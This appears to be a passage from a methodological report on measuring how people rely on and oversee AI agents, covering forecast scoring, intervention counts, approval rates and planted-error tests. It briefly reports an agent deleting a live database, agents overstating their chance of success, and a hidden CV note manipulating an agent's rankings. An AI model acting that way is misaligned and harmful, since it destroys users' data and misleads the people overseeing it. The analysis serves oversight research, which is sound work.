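Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds overall. Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, and resolution is how well the forecasts separate jobs with high success rates from those with low ones. Over many jobs split equally among the three kinds, uncertainty is 0.214. The person who always says 69% has no miscalibration and no resolution, so she scores 0.214. Someone who knows the reliability of each kind has a resolution of 0.081 and scores 0.133, which is the best possible score without knowing more about the individual jobs.

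A low Brier score may mean only that the agent rarely fails. In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), the AI system answered one kind of question correctly more than 95% of the time. Forecasting the average success rate for that kind of question scored 0.039, better than the 0.058 from a more elaborate forecasting method. Researchers should therefore compare users' scores with the score from forecasting the agent's average success rate every time.

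Luck also affects scores based on a few outcomes. A user who correctly gives the agent a 30% chance of succeeding on a tax claim scores 0.09 if it fails and 0.49 if it succeeds. If the researcher has already estimated the agent's reliability on such claims, comparing the forecast with that estimate removes this noise.

### Good forecasts with bad decisions, and the reverse

Five imaginary users who face the three jobs show how much the quality of a user's forecasts can differ from the quality of their decisions. Each Brier score is the average that user would get over many jobs of the three kinds, and regret is for one job of each kind.

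| User | Forecasts for claim, report and booking | Choices | Brier score | Regret, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30%, 80%, 97% | Best choice each time | 0.133 | 0 |
| Ben | 30%, 80%, 97% | Hands over all three unchecked | 0.133 | 63.4 |
| Chloe | 0%, 50%, 94% | Best choice each time | 0.193 | 0 |
| Dan | 69%, 69%, 69% | Checks all three | 0.214 | 11.4 |
| Eva | 99%, 99%, 99% | Hands over all three unchecked | 0.304 | 63.4 |

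Ben's forecasts are as accurate as Anna's, but he ignores his when deciding whether to delegate. Chloe's forecasts are quite inaccurate, but each falls in the correct zone of the decision rule, so the errors don't make her decisions worse. Ben and Eva make the same choices, but better information about the agent would help only Eva.

A researcher can measure this by finding the choice that would be best if the user's forecast were true, then calculating the regret from that choice at the agent's actual reliability. That regret comes from the belief, and any remaining regret comes from the decision. Eva's 63.4 minutes of regret come entirely from her beliefs, while Ben's regret comes entirely from his decisions. The two errors can also cancel out. If Eva did the tax claim herself out of habit, she would lose nothing on it despite her forecast.

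This split holds only if the user and the researcher assume the same stakes. Ben might think that the finance department will catch any mistake and that he will lose nothing by it. If he were right, handing over the expense report unchecked would be the best choice, and he would lose almost nothing by handing over the tax claim. In a workplace, the researcher therefore has to ask people what they think they would lose from a mistake.

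### What people expect and what they do

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults work with a simulated assistant on three kinds of task, with ten questions of each kind. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants forecast how likely the assistant was to get the next question right, then chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. After each question, they saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, then made a new forecast.

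People delegated more when they thought the assistant was more likely to be right, and less when they felt confident in themselves. In the model that includes both factors, a 10-point increase in belief that the assistant was right raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI are the main driver, but the coefficients for the two factors (1.92 and −1.54) each have a standard error above 0.3, so belief may not matter more than self-confidence.

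Participants also learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of forecast with the change Bayes' rule requires for a given starting belief and degree of certainty. For example, someone who starts at 50%, and is as sure of it as if they had already seen ten results, should move to 54.5% after one success. On average, participants moved about half as far as the rule required. The strictest quality checks excluded more than half of the trials from this analysis, but looser checks gave almost the same result.

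Beliefs also carried over from one kind of task to another. For every ten points higher that participants rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. An employee who finishes one job thinking the agent is right 30% of the time, rather than 90%, might therefore start the next job with a forecast 18 points lower. If that lowered her forecast from 60% to 42%, she could decide to do the job herself instead of checking the agent's work. The paper treats any carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict for real agents, because a system that does well at one job is often better than average at others. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests that people take this assumption too far, since its participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against it.

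Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, identified another source of bad forecasts. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on school mathematics problems that people find hard, even though its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether a human or the AI should solve a problem, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

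| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 | 0 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Humans for everything | 10.1 | 4.3 |

When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Using the AI for everything was a common mistake, but the regret, calculated from the success rates, was only 1.2 answers in 20, whereas it would have been 4.3 for never using the AI.

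Mistaken forecasts of an AI's performance also affect which tasks people give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gathered about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong.

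Users cannot simply rely on the agent's own forecast. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. An employee who believed such a forecast would delegate her expense report and check the result when she should write it herself, losing about 12 minutes on average. Predicting an agent's success from the outside is also difficult. An automated predictor in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) had a Brier score of 0.199 before it had seen any of a system's results, so a score near 0.20 is not bad for a user on similarly uncertain tasks.

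### Delegation and advice in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation and advice-taking by the same people. In two tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games with AI teammates they chose from a pool of 16. The AIs ran on older language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

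Delegation happened on "tossup" questions, which any player or AI could interrupt to answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and could not answer that question again. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so by leaving it on they delegated to it before seeing what it would say. On "bonus" questions, teams received advice instead. They agreed on their own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer.

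The teams were right on 42.8% of bonus questions before they saw the AIs' answers and on 81.7% afterwards. The paper reports an under-reliance rate of 3.9% and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, and concludes that under-reliance was more common. The two rates have different denominators, and both change greatly depending on which denominator is used. The error counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

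| Situation | Cases | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance: the team began wrong and did not adopt a right AI answer** | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
| The team was confident in its first answer | 178 | 30 | 16.9% |
| One AI gave the same wrong answer as the team | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 967 | 19 | 2.0% |
| **Over-reliance: the team gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer** | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
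| The two AIs disagreed with each other | 245 | 11 | 4.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

Under-reliance looks rare partly because teams were unsure of their first answer, or had none, in 820 of the 998 cases, so they had little reason to resist the AI. Over-reliance looks rare because an AI agreed with the team's correct answer in 604 of the 666 cases, which gave the team little reason to switch. When neither AI agreed with the team, over-reliance becomes the more frequent error. Teams gave up a right answer 12.9% of the time, based on only eight errors, and kept a wrong one 2.0% of the time. Each bonus answer was worth ten points, so teams still lost more points in total to under-reliance, with 39 errors against 11 for over-reliance.

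The denominators, 998 and 666, also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions recorded. Since a team cannot begin both right and wrong, at least one denominator must include something other than the intended cases. The paper also defines over-reliance in two ways. The definition in the appendix covers only cases in which at least one AI was wrong, while in the main text the 1.7% is a share of all cases in which a team began right. Comparisons with other studies should therefore use the error counts and the narrower situations, and treat the two headline rates as approximate.

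For the muting decisions, Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had muted its AIs at other times, and compared the result with an ideal policy that knew every question and answer in advance. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the ideal moment, and 73% came too late. But eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and those eight captured 79% of the points that ideal muting could have gained. The share of points captured reflects how much teams lost by muting late, which the timing figure doesn't measure because it counts a delay of one question the same as a delay of ten.

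Both figures compare the teams with an ideal policy that had perfect foresight, which is a harsh standard. A team that mutes an AI right after its first few mistakes counts as late, even though the team had no earlier reason to act. A fairer standard would be the best policy available to someone who had seen only the questions played so far.

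## Counting approvals, interruptions and takeovers

Gor and colleagues could tell a well-timed muting from a late one because they knew the answer to every quiz question. Companies that run agents seldom know what the right decision was, but their software records what users did. The logs contain six main kinds of event:

| Event | What the user does | Example from the expense report |
|---|---|---|
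| Approval | Lets a proposed action or plan go ahead | Allows the agent to log in to the card account |
| Rejection | Refuses a proposed action or plan | Refuses to let it e-mail the hotel |
| Plan edit | Changes the plan before the agent starts | Adds a step for separating private spending |
| Interruption | Stops the agent while it is working | Stops it from sorting receipts from the wrong trip |
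| Takeover | Does one or more steps herself | Looks up and enters the exchange rate |
| Answer | Replies to a question from the agent | Tells it which dinner was private |

An intervention is any user action that stops, corrects, redirects or takes over the agent's work, so a plain approval does not count. Researchers have to decide whether to count a correction that the user sends after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of open-source developers working with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. In another 45.7% of turns, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting these messages as interventions makes the intervention rate 11 times as high.

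Small differences in counting rules also change the total. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translated six programs from one programming language to another, with 1 to 11 user interventions each. The agents raised 125 issues for the user, but another agent standing in for the user settled 96 of them, leaving 29 for a person. That count leaves out four quick repairs, such as restarting an agent that had stopped responding. The same work could therefore be reported as 29, 33 or 125 requests for human help.

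### Five ways to calculate a rate

Suppose the employee gives the agent ten expense reports over four sessions. Each report takes the agent 20 steps and 15 minutes. She interrupts the agent 12 times in total.

| Denominator | Number | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 | 6 per 100 actions |
| Turns | 22 | 55 per 100 turns |
| Sessions | 4 | 3 per session |
| Hours of agent work | 2.5 | 4.8 per hour |
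| Tasks | 10 | 1.2 per task |

There are 22 turns because each report starts a turn, and each interruption ends one turn and starts another. Interrupting more often therefore increases both the number of interruptions and the number of turns they are divided by.

Each of these rates can change even if the employee behaves the same way. If the agent works twice as fast, her interruptions rise to 9.6 per hour. If she does all ten reports in one session, the rate per session rises from 3 to 12. The rate per action is most useful for studying how closely she supervises individual steps, and the rate per task for studying how much work the agent leaves her. But neither accounts for how many errors the agent made, which determines how often she needed to step in.

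### Disengagements per mile

Regulators of self-driving cars had the same problem. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report each "disengagement", which happened when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control. Companies publicised their number of disengagements per mile driven. Waymo (2019) announced a rate of 0.09 per 1,000 miles for 2018, a 50% reduction. A year later, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology's capabilities (Claims Journal, 2020).

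The disengagement rate depended on the drivers as well as the cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes two kinds of error in the data. Drivers sometimes took over unnecessarily because they lacked confidence in the car, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car noticed a danger that passed without consequences. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the rate may fall because drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car has not changed. Company policy also affected the rate. According to The Loop's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019), Apple told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its count was high because it required drivers to take over early. A company that wanted a lower rate could have told its drivers to wait longer, which would have made testing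 more dangerous.

The miles were not comparable either, since each company chose its own routes and conditions. Dividing by miles corrects for how far a car drove but not for how difficult the driving was. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use the reports as an example of the general mistake of treating monitoring data as if it came from a fair test.

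California dropped the requirement in April 2026. Under the new rules, companies report events such as hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Most of these events depend less on how readily a test driver takes over. The equivalent for an agent would be to record its errors separately from the user's reactions to them.

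### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action before Claude Code takes it, but they can turn on full auto-approval. New users (fewer than 50 sessions) used it in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

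Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, and the rise rules out the possibility that experienced users simply turn on auto-approval and stop paying attention altogether.

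Other explanations also fit the data, and Anthropic raises some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push beginners towards approving each action, so part of the change may reflect the product's design. People who found the agent unhelpful may have stopped using it before their 750th session, in which case the experienced group was different from the start.

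Counting interruptions per action instead of per turn could reverse the trend. If a beginner's turn contains 10 actions on average and an experienced user's contains 20, the beginner interrupts 5 times per 1,000 actions and the experienced user 4.5 times. Beginners can also reject an action when the agent asks permission, so they have less need to interrupt. A fairer comparison would follow the same people over time and measure the combined rate of rejections and interruptions per action on tasks of similar difficulty.

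Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Even when people monitor actively, they may watch the wrong thing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Supervision helped avoid these traps but narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load.

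Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff gave the agent more autonomy and got better results. It therefore interprets both more interruptions among customers and fewer interventions among staff as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, but a rise or fall in these counts means little without information about the agent's errors.

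The doubled success rate alone doesn't show how much failures fell, because that depends on the starting rate. If success rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, about as much as interventions did (39%). If it rose from 45% to 90%, failures fell by 82%, so staff intervened more often per failure than before. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks and may partly reflect the staff's own corrections.

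An experiment can make a simple count much more informative. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at Meta that detects when a coding agent goes off track and sends it guidance. For 15 days, the system was switched on for a random half of the traffic, and engineers intervened significantly less per session in that half. Because the guidance was randomly assigned and engineers could not see it, they probably intervened less because the agent needed less correction, not because they were less vigilant.

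### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The company argues that the high approval rate suggests many people click through requests without reading them.

They may well do so, but we can't infer over-reliance from either figure without knowing how many actions and plans users should have rejected. The table shows what the same two rejection rates would mean under different assumptions.

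| Items reviewed | Rejected | Assumed to deserve rejection | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest possible unneeded rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions | 30 | 5 | 100% | 25 |
| 1,000 actions | 30 | 100 | 30% | 0 |
| 1,000 plans | 390 | 100 | 100% | 290 |
| 1,000 plans | 390 | 600 | 65% | 0 |

If only 5 actions in 1,000 were bad, users may have caught all of them and approved too little. If 100 were bad, users missed at least 70. In every row, users may also have rejected only sound items, which would make the catch rate zero. A high rejection rate for plans therefore does not prove that users reviewed them carefully. Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because rejecting it is a convenient way to ask for something different.

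The 97% also covers only the requests that users saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Users who switch off every request are not counted in the approval rate, although they may rely on the agent the most. If users mainly exempt safe, routine commands, the remaining requests are riskier than average, and approving 97% of them is more worrying than it first appears. Anthropic also ran a test with planted dangerous commands to find out directly what people miss.

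### Needed and unneeded interventions

A better measure classifies each intervention by whether the agent's work needed it. Suppose Farah and Greg each supervise an agent through the same 200 steps, 10 of which contain an error. Both intervene 12 times, each time on a different step. Farah intervenes on four of the steps with errors, and Greg intervenes on nine.

| | Calculation for Farah | Farah | Calculation for Greg | Greg |
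|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 12 ÷ 200 | 6% | 12 ÷ 200 | 6% |
| Share of interventions that were needed | 4 ÷ 12 | 33% | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Catch rate | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 8 ÷ 190 | 4.2% | 3 ÷ 190 | 1.6% |

Both have the same intervention rate, but Greg is better on every other measure. Studies need to report the catch rate together with the share of interventions that were needed. A user who intervenes only once, on an obvious error, has a catch rate of 10%, even though all of their interventions were needed. Stopping the agent at every step raises the catch rate to 100%, but only 5% of those stops are needed.

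A low share of needed interventions does not prove under-reliance either. If a stop takes 2 minutes and saves 60 minutes when there is an error, it is worth making if the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. Farah's main problem is the six errors she missed, since her eight unneeded stops took only 16 minutes and her four catches saved 240.

Calculating the catch rate requires finding the errors that nobody stopped. Experts can review a sample of steps without knowing where the user intervened, since that knowledge would bias their judgement. Software can cover more runs. Nanda and colleagues used language models to check about 43,000 runs and found misbehaviour, such as ignored instructions or endless loops, in 29% of them. The researchers required at least 80% of the detections to be correct, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may have been fine, and the models will have missed some misbehaviour.

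Anthropic graded real sessions in a similar way, by how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It graded only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval so let some harmful actions through, but this figure does not measure the share that users caught. The flagged sessions may leave out cases in which a user stopped the harm in time.

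When a user intervenes, researchers also can't see what would have happened otherwise. An agent that picks the wrong exchange rate at step 10 may notice the mistake at step 12 and correct it. If the employee stops it at step 11, nobody learns whether it would have done so. If the software saved the state of the task just before the intervention, a researcher can restart the agent from there several times, let it continue without the intervention, and see how often it recovers.

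### Whether the user was in time

Greg's catch rate of 90% would be less impressive if he noticed errors only after they had caused harm. Suppose that two of the ten errors are e-mails containing private card details, addressed to a hotel. Farah stops both before the agent sends them, while Greg notices them only afterward. Each intervention takes 2 minutes. The user loses 60 minutes by missing an error that the agent can still undo, and 300 minutes for each of these e-mails that the agent sends.

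| | Farah | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on 12 interventions | 24 | 24 |
| Reversible errors missed | 6 × 60 = 360 | 1 × 60 = 60 |
| E-mails stopped too late | 0 | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| Total loss, in minutes | 384 | 684 |

Farah now does better, although she caught fewer than half as many errors. Studies should therefore report how many steps passed between each error and the intervention, and what share of irreversible errors users stopped beforehand. Irreversible actions need a separate figure because they are so rare that they would barely affect an average over all actions. Anthropic estimates that they made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers.

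A log may show no intervention because the user had no chance to act. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents and treated the lack of a timely intervention as a different failure from an intervention or handover that went wrong. In one incident from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database, and the business's founder learned of it only afterwards. A researcher could not judge the founder's vigilance from the lack of an intervention in the log. Before counting an error as missed, the researcher should check that the user could see it, had time to react and had a working way to stop the agent.

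### Why people intervene, and in what style

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied user interventions on ordinary websites. Twenty people each did 10 set tasks and 10 of their own choice with an agent in their browser. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and users could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

The participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. They corrected errors, such as when the agent clicked the wrong thing or repeated itself. They enforced preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste they had not thought to mention until they saw the agent choose another. They also helped with tasks the agent handled badly, such as using drop-down menus and solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots. A researcher who sorts interventions into needed and unneeded should count those based on preferences separately.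 Stopping the agent over an unmentioned brand helped the user, but the agent had made no mistake that the user could have caught earlier.

Huq and colleagues describe each user's behaviour with four measures. In an expense report, for example, the agent might do steps 1–9, the employee steps 10 and 11, the agent steps 12–17, and the employee steps 18–20.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
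| Frequency | Separate interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| Intensity | User's steps ÷ agent's steps | 5 ÷ 15 = 33% |
| Position | Average place of the user's steps, from 0 (start) to 1 (end) | 15.6 ÷ 20 = 0.78 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent resumes ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

Grouping the participants by these measures produced four styles:

- Takeover users intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.
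- Hands-on users intervened often and took turns with the agent.
- Hands-off users hardly ever intervened.
- Collaborative users made short, early interventions and gave control back.

Everyone was given the same set tasks, so harder work cannot fully explain the differences. But the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, and with 20 people a different number might have fitted equally well. Participants could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so runs that went badly may be missing. The overall amount of intervention is unclear. The paper's totals of 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions give an intensity of 54%, but its averages per task imply only about 500 human actions and an intensity of 19%.

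None of the four measures accounts for whether the agent was making a mistake. A hands-off user therefore looks the same whether they are over-relying on a poor agent or sensibly leaving a good one alone.

Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Interventions were rare, so a rule that always predicts no intervention was right on 85.3% of steps. Their best model had the same accuracy, although it correctly predicted 22% of the interventions, so they used a score that rewards predicting an intervention at the right step and penalises early false alarms. But the score treats whichever step the user intervened at as the right one. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the user's late interventions as well as the timely ones, so the score doesn't measure whether the user's reliance was appropriate.

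### Acting on questions and relying on silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting because an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action because it is silent. This meaning of reliance is narrower than handing work to an agent in general. The distinction is useful for agents that ask questions, because a user may answer every question carefully but never look at what the agent does without asking.

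The appropriate levels of compliance and reliance depend on where the errors are. Suppose an agent asks a question at 15 of 200 steps, and 6 of those 15 contain a problem. The other 185 steps contain 4 errors that the agent does not mention.

| | Steps | Errors | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Agent is silent | 185 | 4 | 2.2% |

If a careful check takes 2 minutes and catching an error saves 60, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 3.3%. The user should then examine every question the agent asks and skip the steps where it asks nothing, even though she will miss 4 of the 10 errors. If catching an error saves 300 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.7%, and she should check those steps too. Researchers cannot tell from a single intervention rate which policy she follows, so they should count her responses to the agent's questions separately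 from the interruptions she initiates.

Requests for permission differ from questions that an agent asks because it is uncertain. When a product requests permission before nearly every action, people have good reason to give each request less attention. Users who approve 97% of these requests may still heed a rare and specific warning.

Real agents' questions also vary in purpose. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A user who chooses between two reasonable approaches is not responding to a warning, so a measure of compliance should include only questions that point to a possible problem. Anthropic also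 cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, reported that coding agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. About 69% of their data came from Claude Code, so the choice of product probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The two studies drew on different users and may have defined a question differently. If silence is common even when an agent is unsure, users have less reason to rely on it.

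Compliance is easier to measure because the user must respond to each question, and experts can judge whether the answer was right. Reliance on the agent's silence leaves little evidence, because a user who watches every step and finds nothing wrong produces the same log of interventions as one who has left the room. To tell them apart, the software would have to record whether the user opened the agent's window, scrolled through its work or looked at the files it changed.

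## Planting known errors to see whether users catch them

A log of interventions shows what users stopped, but researchers still have to find the errors that users did not stop. They can avoid this search by planting known errors in the agent's work and recording whether users notice them.

### How to plant an error

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether employees check the exchange rates in their expense reports. She takes a correct draft, changes the rate at step 10, and carries the wrong amounts through to the form, because a total that didn't match the line items would reveal the error. She gives the wrong version to a random half of the participants and the correct version to the rest. She records whether each participant noticed the error, whether they corrected it, how long they took, and how confident they were that the report was right.

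The researcher needs to record noticing and correcting separately, because a user may notice an error and choose not to correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who saw that an agent had found only five of six relevant recipes and decided that five was enough.

Researchers can also ask users afterwards whether they noticed anything wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. At the end, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Asking at the end avoids alerting people during the tasks, but every task contained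 an attack, so the study could not show how often people would have answered "yes" if the agents had not been manipulated. The paper also gives the size of this group as 101 in one place and 183 in another, so the precision of the 8.6% is unclear.

An AI assistant may refuse to plant errors in its own work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. When they instructed the assistant to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plan. They now use code to insert errors after the assistant has written its draft. The errors imitate common faults in machine-written summaries, such as a claim that isn't in the source or the omission of an important point.

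Researchers have less control if they wait for the AI to make its own mistakes. On one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, the assistant left a certain fault in its work in 9 of 10 runs. After they added six facts to the materials, without changing the candidate's job, the rate fell to 4 in 10. Researchers should also record whether participants ask an AI to check the work, because a high catch rate might reflect the AI's skill rather than the user's. Given a flawed draft and its source, the assistant in this test corrected every error in all 15 runs.

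### Telling a discerning user from a suspicious one

As with interventions, the catch rate (the share of errors caught) means little without the false-alarm rate (the share of correct work rejected), because a user who rejects everything catches every error.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each piece of work gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty work looks worse on average, but some correct work looks bad and some faulty work looks fine. The reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than a certain threshold. Sensitivity (*d*′) measures how well the reviewer separates faulty from correct work, and the criterion (*c*) measures where the threshold lies. A positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to reject work, and a negative one means the reviewer rejects it readily. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the formulas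 are:

- *d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)
- *c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The formulas assume that impressions of correct and faulty work follow bell curves of equal width.

Suppose three people each review 100 lines of expense reports, 20 of which contain a planted error.

| | Errors caught | Correct lines rejected | *d*′ | *c* | Lines judged correctly |
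|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.81 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Ivan | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1.81 | −0.38 | 74% |
| Julia | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |

Ivan catches more errors than Hana only because he is more suspicious of everything. Julia catches as many as Ivan without his extra false alarms, so she is better at telling correct lines from faulty ones. Hana scores higher than Ivan on plain accuracy, but both would score 80% if half the lines were faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check other AI systems' work, likewise warns that a checker's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling correct work from faulty work or because it has become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that measuring agreement with the AI also hides such shifts.

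Whether Hana or Ivan has the better threshold depends on the costs. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best one. In terms of this example, a reviewer should reject a line if its appearance is at least β times as likely for a faulty line as for a correct one, where:

β = (correct lines ÷ faulty lines) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error wastes 60 minutes and a needless rejection wastes 30, β is 4 × 0.5 = 2, almost the same as Hana's threshold. Her mistakes waste 600 minutes and Ivan's waste 840. If a needless rejection wastes only 6 minutes, β falls to 0.4, close to Ivan's threshold of 0.5. His mistakes then waste 264 minutes and hers waste 408. A reviewer therefore over-relies on the agent when their threshold is too lenient for the stakes, and under-relies on it when their threshold is too strict.

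These calculations need more than a few planted errors per person. If a participant catches the only planted error, *H* is 1 and *d*′ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, which gives 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, but that figure is weak evidence of how well the person catches errors. The researcher also needs a standard for what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that a researcher must first choose a standard of fairness.

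### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic planted errors to test how well people review permission requests in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

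Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
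| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people like these testers had reviewed every command the check allowed, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

Testers' performance also fell during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell whether they stopped paying attention and became worse at recognising danger or just became more willing to approve everything. The table shows two possibilities.

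| Refusals of harmless prompts (assumed) | *d*′ early | *d*′ after 50 prompts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 0.93 | 0.24 | Testers became worse at telling dangerous from harmless |
| 3%, falling to 0.5% | 0.93 | 0.93 | Testers became readier to approve |

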